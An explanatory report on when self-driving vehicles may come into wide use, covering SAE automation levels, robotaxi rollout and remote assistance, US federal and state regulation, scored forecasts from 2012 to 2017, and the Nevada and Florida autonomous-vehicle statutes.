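# How soon self-driving vehicles can be in wide use: state laws, road testing and the roads themselves

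## What a self-driving vehicle is and who decides where it may drive

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle that can do all of its own driving, at least under set conditions. Its automated driving system consists of the sensors, computers and software that together monitor the road, steer, brake and accelerate. Americans can use such vehicles today mainly as robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers on demand in certain cities. The robotaxi company Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). "Driverless" here means that nobody in the vehicle is able or expected to drive.

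Companies and newspapers use "self-driving" and a few other terms loosely, but any estimate of when these vehicles will be in wide use depends on what those terms mean.

### The SAE levels

Engineers and regulators mostly use a scale from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering. Its *J3016_201806 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) defines six levels, from 0 to 5, by how much of the driving the machine does on a sustained basis. The examples below follow IIHS and the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

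| Level | Who does the driving | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person; the car may warn, or brake for a moment | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | The person, with steady help in either steering or speed | Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead |
| 2 | The person, who must watch at all times while the car handles steering and speed together | Ford's BlueCruise |
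| 3 | The system, in set conditions; a person in the driver's seat must take over on request | A "traffic jam chauffeur" |
| 4 | The system, in set conditions, with no person needed | Waymo's robotaxi |
| 5 | The system, in all conditions | None exists |

A car that can brake hard on its own can still be Level 0, because the levels count only "sustained" automation. Momentary braking and warning lights don't change the driver's job.

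Level 2 causes the most confusion. A Level 2 car can stay in its lane and keep its distance from other cars for long stretches of highway, so from the driver's seat it can feel much like a robotaxi. But the driver is still responsible for noticing a stalled truck ahead. *Driving Automation Definitions* puts it plainly: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." The driver is the only backup when a Level 2 system misses something, and people do this job badly. IIHS points to the fatigue that comes from monotonous supervision and to drivers who trust the system too much.

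Brand names add to the confusion. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, notes that the feature Tesla sells as "Full Self-Driving" still requires constant human supervision. (Tesla's robotaxi service is separate from this feature.) Sales of Level 2 cars, however large, therefore don't measure how far self-driving vehicles have spread.

Level 3 vehicles don't qualify as self-driving either, because someone must sit in the driver's seat and take over when the system alerts them. But SAE and many state laws classify Level 3 systems as automated driving systems, so a statute on "automated vehicles" usually covers more than the Level 4 and 5 vehicles that can travel empty.

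### Operating conditions

Every Level 4 vehicle is designed to drive only under certain operating conditions (roads, speeds, weather and hours), which engineers call its operational design domain. Waymo listed these conditions for California's regulators in its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026). The statement covers roads including freeways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, at every speed limit and every hour of the day. It also covers all rain and fog, though the software tends to slow the car down in them. It rules out driverless operation when snow or ice has accumulated widely on the roadway, and it includes a map of the permitted area.

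If conditions go beyond these limits, the car is designed to reach a "minimal risk condition", typically by stopping at the side of the road. Under the California DMV's *Proposed regulatory text* (2025), the manufacturer also certifies that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside the conditions it has named.

A company may not offer rides everywhere it has approval to drive, and that approval can later be restricted. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had approved freeways for Waymo by March 2025, but the company kept public rides on urban and suburban streets until November 12 of that year. It then opened freeways to some paying riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025). On November 11, 2026, the DMV restricted freeway driving under Waymo's permit after cars had repeatedly entered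 closed work zones. It called them an "imminent hazard", according to Kelety's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The restriction made the list of operating conditions that Waymo had filed in August out of date.

Snow will be the next test of where self-driving vehicles can operate. In September 2026 Waymo opened rides in Denver, which averages about 56 inches of snow a year. Nashville, previously Waymo's coldest city, averages under five. The company did not say whether its cars would drive in snow, according to TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*. A robotaxi that stays in the depot on snowy days is still a Level 4 vehicle, but a transport planner who has to move commuters in January may reasonably decide that it is not in wide use.

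### From closed course to public service

Developers bring a vehicle into service in stages, most of which remove a protection. They start on a closed course, a private track where engineers can recreate a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, as often as they like without putting the public at risk. They then test the car on public roads with a safety driver, a trained person who watches the system and can take over. The next stage is driverless testing, without the safety driver. Employees then ride in the car, followed by members of the public, often a few at a time.

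In 2026 Waymo was at different stages of this process in different places. AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) described the company's plans to begin there by mapping streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel. Waymo was further along in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, where it would remove the human supervisors, as Holt (2026) reported on July 8 in *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*. Eight weeks later, Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported that the company was gradually admitting the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, but did not list Las Vegas.

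The eight weeks cover only the last steps for a company that already had years of driving experience. In Phoenix, Waymo began driverless tests in 2017 and opened its driverless service to the public three years later. California gave the company the state's first permit for driverless testing in October 2018, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018). Waymo said in its application that its driverless cars kept to areas where it had already tested them extensively, and that it still ran a separate fleet with test drivers.

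A developer can have to return to an earlier stage when it adds a new kind of road, even in a city it already serves. Waymo's executives told Axios that they had tested on freeways for more than a year, with employees and their guests aboard, before they let the public ride there. Since the order of November 2026, the company has returned to an even earlier stage, testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

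California requires a manufacturer to test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply for deployment, the legal term for use by the public (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Elsewhere, developers mostly decide the order of these steps themselves, so a headline about a "launch" can refer to anything from mapping cars to paid rides.

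### Remote assistance

Remote assistance is advice that a person at a distance gives a driverless car when its software cannot interpret a scene. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern and the system cannot tell which lane they close. The system sends the question to an agent, who looks at live camera feeds and a 3D picture of the scene, rewinds the video if necessary, and replies. In the hardest cases the agent can propose a path. According to Waymo, the automated driving system stays in control throughout and may reject the advice.

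Staffing levels partly support that account. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for roughly 43 cars. Even with half the fleet parked, each agent would have too many cars to drive at once. However, the ratio does not show how often the cars need help, and there is no public figure for this. Senator Markey's office asked seven companies for one, and all seven declined to answer.

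In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman objects to how Waymo describes the arrangement. He argues that the company can say the vehicle is "in charge" of the driving without denying that a human does some of it. His objection holds in limited cases. Tesla told the senator that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a US-based Event Response Team that can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

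A remote agent's advice can also do harm, even when the agent isn't steering the car. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The car's software could have rejected the agent's answer but did not.

A robotaxi still drives itself on an ordinary trip, even when human agents can help it remotely. But a service whose cars often need help must hire more agents as it adds cars, which will slow its growth. Outsiders cannot work out by how much without knowing how often the cars need help.

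### Who regulates what

In the United States, the federal government has long regulated the vehicle, and the states have regulated the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, explained this division to state legislatures in its 2017 guidance, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*. NHTSA writes and enforces the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set out how manufacturers must build vehicles, and manages recalls. The states license drivers, register vehicles, make and enforce traffic law, regulate insurance and liability, and inspect vehicles if they choose.

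Federal regulation works largely after the fact. No federal official approves a new model before it goes on sale; the manufacturer certifies that it meets the standards, as NHTSA has explained. If the design later proves to pose an unreasonable risk, the manufacturer must recall the vehicle even if it met every standard, according to *Here's Where Federal Automated Driving Law Stands*, a late-2024 primer by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith. Where a federal standard covers some aspect of a vehicle's performance, it preempts state law, meaning that a state may not impose a different standard.

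The traditional division of authority gives neither the states nor the federal government a test of whether a driverless car can drive competently. A state examiner can test whether a person knows the rules and can turn left across traffic. In a driverless car that skill belongs to the vehicle, which seems to make it a federal concern, but Smith observes that the federal standards do not specify how an automated driving system must perform. They cover such things as brakes, lights and the protection of occupants. Many of them assume a person at the controls, so a manufacturer that wants to leave out the pedals may need an exemption.

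Older rules can also obstruct these vehicles by accident. NHTSA cited state laws that require a driver to keep one hand on the steering wheel. Traffic tickets are a similar problem, because a police officer who stops an empty car has nobody to ticket. California did not change its rules to allow citations for driverless cars until 2026, as ABC7 News reported in *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026).

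Congress has passed no statute that sets safety standards for automated driving, so the states have made their own rules. They already control how people use the roads, and without a federal standard, little preempts their rules on automated driving. Those rules differ widely. According to IIHS's table of state laws, *Highly automated vehicles* (2026), Texas allows deployment with no licensed driver, while New York allows only testing, with a licensed driver in the vehicle.

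Waymo's trouble with road works in 2026 led to both a federal recall and a state restriction. In June the company filed a federal recall report that described more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones, Potter writes. Federal recall power applies nationwide. In November the California DMV used the state's power over operation to restrict Waymo's permit. That order applied only in California, but Waymo chose to stop its freeway rides across the country, including those in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

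### Chronology

- 2009: Google starts the self-driving car project that later becomes Waymo.
- 2011: Nevada becomes the first state to authorize self-driving vehicles on public roads, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *Automated Driving*.
- 2017: Waymo begins driverless tests in Phoenix.
- October 2018: California grants Waymo the state's first permit for driverless testing.
- 2020: Waymo opens its driverless service in Phoenix to the public.
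- November 2025: Waymo offers its first public freeway rides.
- November 2026: California bars Waymo from its freeways and the company pauses freeway rides nationwide, with no reopening announced by early December.

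## Stating a forecast that can be checked: the predictions of 2012 to 2017

On September 25, 2012, Governor Jerry Brown signed California's first law on self-driving cars at Google's headquarters. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told the audience that they could "count on one hand the number of years" before people could "experience this", the Mountain View Voice (2012) reported. He expected a "broad subset" of Google's employees to test the cars within a year, and the public to have the technology "several years after that".

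Whether Brin was right depends on what he meant by "experience". His five-year deadline was September 2017. Waymo (2020) dates the first ride on public roads to October 2015, almost two years before the deadline. On that ride, Steve Mahan, who is blind, traveled through Austin in a small prototype with a top speed of 25 miles per hour. In 2017 the company began to carry selected residents of the Phoenix area, with a test driver at the wheel. Ordinary customers could not order a driverless car until October 2020, three years after the deadline.

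A checkable forecast states what must have happened, where, by what date, and how it will be counted. Forecasters tend to leave out the counting method. Someone who predicts the number of rides in California, for example, can name the figures that the state's Public Utilities Commission publishes as the measure, so that both sides of a later argument use the same number.

### Eight predictions and their scores

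Brin's remark is one of eight in the table below. IEEE, a professional organization for engineers, gave some of its members' views in a press release, reprinted in The Auto Channel's *Look Ma, No Hands! Driverless Vehicles* (2012). Nissan (2013) and Ford announced their plans in their own releases. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made his promise on a call that Fortune (2016) covered. Automotive Industries reported the market figures, which come from the research firm IHS Automotive. Todd Litman, founder of the Victoria Transport Policy Institute, wrote for transport planners. His projections in the magazine article *Ready or waiting?* (Litman, 2014) appeared beside comments from other specialists, including the consultant Jack Opiola.

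In this report, a forecast counts as too vague if two reasonable people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether it came true.

| Who and when | Milestone as worded | Date promised | What had happened by then | Score in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, September 2012 | People will be able to "experience this" | September 2017 | Selected riders near Phoenix, with a test driver aboard | Too vague |
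| IEEE members, September 2012 | "up to 75 percent of cars on the road" | 2040 | Not yet due | Too vague: "up to" sets no minimum |
| Nissan, August 2013 | "multiple, commercially-viable Autonomous Drive vehicles" | 2020 | Nissan sold Level 2 driver assistance and no self-driving car | Too vague; missed if it meant self-driving |
| IHS Automotive, January 2014 | Worldwide sales of "nearly 230 thousand" self-driving cars a year | 2025 | Robotaxi fleets numbered in the thousands | Missed |
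| Jack Opiola, January 2014 | Cars that drive themselves on interstates and in congested cities are "a lifetime away" | None in "our lifetimes" | Paid driverless rides in cities from 2020 and on freeways from 2025 | Wrong: too slow |
| Litman, January 2014 | "expensive novelties" with "a licensed driver at the wheel"; then about 50% of new sales, 30% of the fleet and 40% of travel | 2020s, perhaps 2030s; then the 2040s | Driverless rides from 2020; the shares are not yet due | First part too slow; second part open |
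| Ford, August 2016 | A "high-volume, fully autonomous SAE level 4-capable vehicle in commercial operation" | 2021 | No such vehicle in service | Missed |
| Elon Musk, October 2016 | A Tesla drives from Los Angeles to New York without "a single touch" | End of 2017 | No such drive | Missed |

Ford's promise is the best worded of the eight, which is partly why its failure is so clear. The company named the SAE level, the kind of service and the year, and said the vehicle would have no steering wheel or pedals. The only vague term was "high-volume", which had no number attached. If Ford had put forty cars on the road in 2021, people could have argued about whether that was enough. A tighter version would read: by December 31, 2021, at least 1,000 Ford vehicles without steering wheels will be carrying paying passengers in the United States, according to state permit records. Ford called its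 statement an "intent", and its list of risks covered weak demand, defects, regulation and cybersecurity, but not the possibility that the driving software wouldn't be ready.

Musk's promise is also easy to check because it involves one car, one route and one date. He called it a goal he felt "pretty good" about. Business Insider (2019) found that in 2015 he expected a cross-country drive by 2018, then brought the date forward to 2017. By March 2019, with no drive completed, he expected cars that needed no intervention by 2020, according to the same article. A forecast that stays one or two years away as time passes gives little information about when the event will happen. In April 2019 Musk also predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis within the following year. Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, five years after the date he gave, with a safety monitor in the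 passenger seat. By November 2026 it was running cars without a monitor in eight cities in Texas and Florida, but on a far smaller scale than he had predicted.

The IEEE figure has the opposite fault, because almost nothing could refute it. Even if only 5 percent of cars are self-driving in 2040, "up to 75 percent" will still be true. Readers of the press may not have noticed the words "up to". Design Engineering's *Driverless Cars to dominate by 2040, says IEEE* includes them in the article but not in the line beneath the headline.

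Nissan never defined "Autonomous Drive". The cars it demonstrated in 2013 could keep to a highway lane, change lanes and avoid collisions, which a Level 2 system can now do. But the company also promised "true independence and mobility" for old and disabled people, and those who cannot drive would need a car that works without a driver. Nissan kept its word if it meant driver assistance, since it was selling its ProPILOT system in several models before 2020, but not if it meant driverless cars.

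The IHS numbers raise a different problem, the confusion of yearly sales with the number of vehicles in use. In June 2016 the firm raised its forecast for 2025 from nearly 230,000 sales to nearly 600,000. It expected growth of 43 percent a year over the following decade, as its research director, Egil Juliussen, explained in a statement that the trade magazine Collision Repair quoted. That same month Fortune (2016) reported the forecast as nearly 21 million self-driving cars "on the world's roads by 2035". The arithmetic points elsewhere:

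600,000 × 1.43¹⁰ ≈ 21 million

So 21 million must be the sales for the single year 2035, and the total on the roads would be far larger. IHS's 2014 study had forecast nearly 54 million vehicles in use by 2035, with sales of 11.8 million that year. A total of 21 million would have been a steep cut, but both articles describe an increase. A planner who took the newspaper figure at face value would have misread the forecast by a wide margin.

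IHS more than doubled a forecast for 2025 that was already far too high. Early in 2026, after years of growth, Waymo's whole fleet had about 3,000 vehicles, and the Chinese operators' fleets were also in the thousands.

### From the first ride to most of the miles

In 2015 Chris Urmson, who then led Google's self-driving project, said his son would not have to get a license when he became old enough to drive in 2019, because self-driving cars would be everywhere by then. In *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions*, Litman (2026) gives this as an example of optimism. The project opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, so Urmson's date was about a year too early for the first public service, but it will be decades too early for self-driving cars to be everywhere.

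Five milestones are easy to run together in a sentence such as "self-driving cars will be here by 2020":

1. Members of the public can take a driverless ride somewhere. Waymo reached this on October 8, 2020, in the Phoenix area.
2. Driverless services operate in many cities. This happened in 2026, if 14 American cities count as many.
3. A household can buy a self-driving car. The large carmakers do not yet sell one in the United States.
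4. Self-driving vehicles make up a large share of new sales.
5. Self-driving vehicles cover a large share of all the miles that Americans drive.

Unlike most of the well-known predictions, an expert forecast that Underwood compiled at the University of Michigan separated technical, market and policy milestones.

Even the first milestone needs a careful definition, because a forecaster could defend 2017, 2019 or 2020 as the year driverless cars arrived in Phoenix. In November 2017 John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, announced that minivans were driving near Phoenix with no test driver, in an area that would eventually cover about 600 square miles, according to Fortune (2017). A few hundred "early riders" began riding without safety drivers in the summer of 2019, but they had signed agreements not to discuss it, according to Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona*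 (2020). In 2020, before the service opened to the public, only 5 to 10 percent of Waymo's rides were driverless. The service that opened that October had more than 300 minivans and covered roughly 50 square miles, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Begins Fully Driverless Rides for All Arizona Customers*.

Counts of cities also depend on what is counted. Compton put Waymo's total at 14 in early September 2026, when the company was still admitting riders gradually in three of them. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that two of the three, San Diego and Tampa, opened to anyone with the app on October 14, along with San Antonio. A forecast of "service in 14 cities" should therefore specify whether cities with a waiting list count. The International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that driverless taxis operate commercially in more than 20 cities worldwide, and it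 describes Level 5 cars as "not currently in sight". Both statements are correct, but a careless reader could quote the first as proof that self-driving cars exist or the second as proof that they don't.

Old forecasts can use the same level number for different kinds of vehicle, so comparing them by number is misleading. In 2014 Litman used a scale from NHTSA on which Level 4 was the top and meant a vehicle that could do all the driving for an entire trip. On the SAE scale, which Ford used in 2016, a Level 4 vehicle drives itself only under set conditions.

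The third milestone did not come first, although many in the car industry had assumed it would. In 2014, IHS expected self-driving cars with ordinary driver's controls to appear before 2025 and cars without them to follow around 2030. Instead, Tesla's two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, began carrying paying passengers in Austin in September 2026, while Tesla's customers could still buy only a supervised Level 2 feature for their own cars. Ford missed its 2021 date but got the order right. *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* (Durbin, 2016) reported that the company planned ride-hailing first and sales to consumers later.

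Large shares of sales and of miles are much further off, because people keep their cars for a long time. In Litman's projection for the 2040s, the share depends heavily on the measure. Self-driving vehicles would make up half of new sales, 40 percent of travel and 30 percent of the fleet. Their share of travel would be higher than their share of the fleet because owners drive newer cars more.

Today's numbers are far below any of these. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month there. That is about 51,000 a day in a state of about 39 million people. If each resident makes two trips a day, Waymo provides fewer than one in a thousand of those trips. Nearly half of the miles its cars drove had no passenger aboard, so anyone forecasting a "share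 of miles" has to specify whether empty miles count, because if they do, a company could raise its share by driving empty cars.

### Why the dates slipped

People have blamed the missed predictions on the law, the roads, a death in Tempe, money, and the variety of unusual events in traffic. Dates help to test these explanations, because a cause cannot come after its effect. Comparing companies that worked under the same conditions but fared differently also helps.

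Legal limits affect which cities get a service, but they explain little about why these early forecasts failed. The law did look like a serious obstacle in 2016, when California's preliminary rules prohibited driverless cars that lacked a steering wheel or a brake pedal, and Ford was planning a car with neither. Korosec (2016) reported that Mark Fields, then Ford's chief executive, did not seem too worried. Musk said that Tesla would need time for both software validation and regulatory approval. But the drive to New York was a demonstration, and a Tesla employee could have sat behind the wheel the whole way without driving, so the lack of approval for driverless cars did not prevent it. Arizona's law allowed Waymo to remove its test drivers in 2017, yet the company still needed almost three more years to open the service to ordinary customers.

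Roads explain even less. Alberto Broggi, an engineering professor who spoke for IEEE in 2012, said infrastructure was often the largest barrier to intelligent transportation, but thought self-driving cars had an advantage because they could use existing roads. Nissan also wanted its car to carry all the equipment it needed. The optimists were right on this point, since Waymo began its service on ordinary streets in the Phoenix suburbs.

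The death in Tempe, Arizona, had a more visible effect. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving test car. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. The software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

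Uber stopped its road tests everywhere, Arizona's governor suspended the company's testing in the state, and Toyota paused its tests on public roads. Uber resumed testing on Pittsburgh streets that December, on a much smaller scale and with two employees in each car. Two years later it agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer.

The crash was a turning point for Uber, but it cannot explain why Brin and Musk missed their deadlines, which had passed before it happened. It delayed Waymo, the leading company, only briefly, if at all. Seven months after the crash, Waymo had California's first permit for driverless testing, and by the summer of 2019 it was carrying its early riders without safety drivers. The visible delay to the industry as a whole was a matter of months, though the crash may also have made other developers more careful in ways that do not show in the dates.

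Ford gave financial reasons for closing Argo AI in October 2022. It owned the self-driving company with Volkswagen, and Argo had started in 2017 with $1 billion. Ford's finance chief, John Lawler, said that profitability was "a long way out" and that robotaxis would take billions more, according to CBS News' *Ford disbands Argo AI autonomous vehicle unit, posts loss*. A journalism site at CUNY, the City University of New York, noted that most large investments in self-driving had not paid off by then. But Ford's deadline was 2021, and it was still paying for Argo throughout that year, so lack of money explains why Ford gave up but not why it had no service to keep going after five years of spending.

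That leaves the difficulty of driving itself, especially in situations too unusual for engineers to have planned for. Litman's 2026 report collects warnings that some specialists gave about this at the time. In 2017 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that people underestimated the basic science still needed before cars could anticipate "unusual, dangerous situations". Raquel Urtasun, who then ran Uber's self-driving laboratory in Toronto, thought the industry was "fairly close" to self-driving cars on a small set of roads but said that nobody had a solution reliable enough to work everywhere, a distinction that has held up well.

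If she was right, the first services should have appeared in small, well-tested areas and spread slowly from there, as Waymo's did. Waymo's trouble with freeway work zones in 2026 fits the same pattern, since closures and cones keep changing otherwise familiar roads.

Litman's imagined example of the problem, a computer "flummoxed" by teenagers in zombie kangaroo costumes, is unconvincing because a car can avoid a moving object the size of a person without identifying the costume. Uber's software failed in a much more ordinary case, when a woman was crossing the road with a bicycle. The effects of technical difficulty and money are also hard to separate. Each unusual situation takes engineers' time, so having more of them to solve delays profit. Waymo had to solve the same problems as Ford, but its parent company kept funding the work.

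### The forecasts that were too slow

Some of the cautious forecasters also did badly. Opiola wrote in January 2014 that a car able to master urban driving without human help "isn't going to happen in our lifetimes. Full stop!" Less than seven years later, Waymo's customers were riding through Phoenix suburbs without a driver, and from November 2025 some customers could also take the freeway. Opiola could argue that Waymo's remote agents still give human help, or that the freeway rides stopped after a year. But he had pictured a passenger reading a newspaper while the car dealt with pedestrians and buses, and that is now an ordinary trip in San Francisco.

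Litman made a smaller error. He expected a licensed driver at the wheel through the 2020s and perhaps the 2030s, because he was thinking of cars that people buy. He doubted that middle-income families could buy a car able to chauffeur a non-driver before the 2040s or 2050s, and he may yet be right. But a blind person in Phoenix can already ride in a robotaxi for a fare, without buying a car. Paul Sorensen of the RAND Corporation, commenting in the same article, did consider a "driverless taxi" service. He declined to give dates and advised planners to make adaptive plans that would work reasonably well however things turned out.

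Cautious forecasts can also become outdated. In his April 2026 update, Litman still writes that automated fleets cannot operate in heavy rain, citing a source from 2022, but Waymo's operating conditions for California now include all rain. Although the first milestone came sooner than he expected, his long-range dates are now later. In 2014 he expected most vehicles to be capable of driving themselves in the 2050s, and he now expects half of the fleet to be self-driving by 2060.

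Errors in either direction cause problems for planners. In that same 2014 article, Peter Samuel, who wrote about toll roads, suggested that by 2020 vehicles on many roads could steer accurately enough to use much narrower lanes. If a highway department had rebuilt its roads on his advice, human drivers would have had to use the narrow lanes for decades. A city that took Opiola's advice would have had no rules for pick-up points when the robotaxis came. Some forecasts are still vague. The World Economic Forum expects "large-scale" robotaxi services to remain limited to "select" cities for the next decade, and anyone checking that forecast in ten years will first have to decide how many cities count as "select".

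## Reading what a state's law allows: Nevada, Florida and Michigan

State law explains little about why the early forecasts failed, but it sets the earliest date a driverless service can open in a given state, and a forecaster has to read the statute to find that date. Nevada, Florida and Michigan all now let a car drive with nobody aboard, but none of them did at first.

### Six questions for any statute

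1. Who counts as the driver?
2. Must a human be in the vehicle?
3. Does the law allow public use, or only testing?
4. Who approves a service, and who can withdraw the approval?
5. How much insurance must the company carry, and for which activity?
6. May cities add rules of their own?

Nevada law uses "autonomous vehicle" for SAE Levels 3 to 5 and "fully autonomous vehicle" for Levels 4 and 5 only. Only a fully autonomous vehicle may travel empty, so a reader who misses the word "fully" could wrongly conclude that a Level 3 vehicle may do so too.

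Who counts as the driver matters because traffic codes put most duties on a "driver" or "operator". If the legislature gives that role to the person who switches the system on, that person needs a license and can get the ticket. If it gives the role to the system, nobody needs a license, but there may be nobody to punish for a violation. Miller Canfield's *Michigan’s New Automated Vehicle Legislation* identifies such a gap in Michigan's 2016 act. If an automated car outside a ride network broke the speed limit, the law firm writes, "it doesn't seem that anyone would be liable".

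Automated driving can be legal in a state whose laws don't mention it. Michigan's vehicle code had no rules on automated driving before 2013, but carmakers could already test on public roads there with special plates.

The fourth question has two common answers. In some states, an agency grants permits company by company. California does this, so its DMV could restrict Waymo's freeway driving in November 2026. In other states, the statute itself allows every vehicle that meets its conditions. A company can start sooner under the second kind of law, but officials have no permit to suspend if something goes wrong.

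### Nevada

Nevada passed the country's first law on autonomous vehicles in June 2011, after Google lobbied for it. The act left most decisions to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The section headings in Justia's *Chapter 482A* (2011) indicate that the department was to write the regulations and create a driver's license endorsement for operating autonomous vehicles.

The department had its regulations ready by early 2012. To test, a company had to show that its technology had already driven 10,000 miles, post a bond of $1 million to $3 million depending on the size of its fleet, and keep two people in the car. The legal operator was the person who engaged the system, even if that person was not in the car. The regulations also allowed members of the public with the endorsement to use certified cars, but nobody had such a car to sell.

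In May 2012 the department gave Google the first test license, for a Toyota Prius with a red license plate. Officials had ridden in the car in Las Vegas. Mark Harris later reported in the magazine IEEE Spectrum that Google had chosen the route and set limits on the roads and weather, and that its engineers had taken control twice during the drive. The license was good evidence that a trained crew could test the car safely, but much weaker evidence of how the car would manage alone.

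In 2013 the legislature amended the chapter to add an insurance requirement for testing and a rule that a human operator must sit where he or she can take over at once. In 2017 it rewrote the definitions around the SAE levels and let fully autonomous vehicles travel with no one aboard. Section 482A.200 created the license endorsement in 2011. Since 2017 it has provided that no state traffic law requires a human driver in a fully autonomous vehicle that is driving itself.

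The Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 482A* (2026), now in force, requires an empty car to be able to obey traffic law and to reach a minimal risk condition, such as a complete stop, if its driving system fails. For most purposes the system takes the place of the driver. Anyone testing a vehicle must report a crash within ten business days if it injures someone or causes more than about $750 of damage.

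The department that wrote the rules in 2012 now has little authority to write new ones. It may adopt regulations only if they add no requirements to those in the chapter, and each regulation can take effect only after at least 180 days. The largest administrative fine is $2,500, a small sum for a robotaxi company. Cities and counties may not impose any tax, fee or other requirement.

Nevada regulates the ride business more than the car. A taxi company that wants to use driverless cars must hold two further permits, one as an "autonomous vehicle network company" and one to carry passengers in such vehicles, according to Public.Law's *Use of fully autonomous vehicles*. Both permits come under chapter 706B, so a reader who checks only chapter 482A would miss them.

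Insurance is another reason to check the statute. The IIHS table of state laws lists Nevada as a state that allows deployment and requires at least $5 million in liability coverage, but the statute applies the $5 million requirement to a person who "begins testing". An insurer pricing a commercial service would also need to check the rules on ride networks.

### Florida

Florida's first law, of April 2012, was initially more permissive than Nevada's. Anyone with a valid driver's license could operate an autonomous vehicle in autonomous mode, with no special endorsement. As in Nevada, the operator was the person who engaged the system, even if that person was not in the car. The conditions applied to testing, for which a developer needed $5 million of insurance and, except on a closed course, a human in the car who could intervene.

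In 2016 the legislature removed those testing conditions. The remaining text, in the Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles; operation* (2016), let any licensed driver operate a suitably equipped car on the state's roads. A licensed person could now legally send out an empty car. But the law still required a licensed operator, so a company with hundreds of robotaxis would have had to determine which employee was "operating" each one.

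The 2019 act solved this problem. A fully autonomous vehicle needs no licensed human operator, aboard or elsewhere, and the system counts as the operator whenever it is engaged, according to the copy of the law in Syfert's *Florida Statute 316.85* (2025). Florida's driver's license chapter also "does not apply" when such a vehicle drives itself without a human operator, under the section published as the Florida Senate's *Exemption* (2025).

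Drivers in a crash must also give their details and help the injured. An empty car cannot do this, so the bill exempted fully autonomous vehicles from those duties, according to a Florida Senate summary. For cars with a teleoperation system, which lets a person drive or supervise from a distance, the bill required the remote human operator to be in the United States and hold an American license. A company whose overseas agents only give advice could argue that the rule does not apply to it, so the dispute over what Waymo's agents do has legal consequences too.

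Florida's section 316.85 doesn't require any agency to approve a driverless car. A robotaxi network must follow the state's law for ride-hailing companies such as Uber, except the parts that make sense only for a human driver. It must also carry at least $1 million of primary liability coverage, according to IIHS. Florida once required $5 million for a test with a human in the car.

Cities may not tax robotaxis, charge them fees or regulate them as vehicles for hire. Airports and seaports, however, may charge robotaxi companies what they charge similar services and decide where the cars wait and pick people up. A planner in Tampa therefore has no say over whether robotaxis come, but the airport can decide which curb they use. Waymo began admitting the public in Tampa in September 2026, as Compton reported. The statewide permission had then been in place for seven years.

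### NHTSA's advice of 2013

By the spring of 2013, Nevada, Florida and California all had laws on self-driving vehicles, and other legislatures were drafting theirs. That May, NHTSA's *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles* advised states to allow testing but not yet general use by the public.

NHTSA advised against public use mainly because nobody had yet shown the technology to be safe enough for ordinary drivers. For example, it was unclear whether a person who had stopped paying attention could take back control in time. A developer can train its test drivers, choose their routes and end a test when the weather turns, but it has no such control over a customer who has bought the car. Testing would also produce the missing evidence. NHTSA discouraged states from writing detailed technical standards while the designs were still changing. If a state allowed public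 use anyway, the agency wanted a licensed driver in the driver's seat, ready to take over.

This advice was reasonable for the cars of 2013, which all relied on a person as the backup, but it did not bind the states. Florida dropped its testing conditions in the spring of 2016, while the advice was still current.

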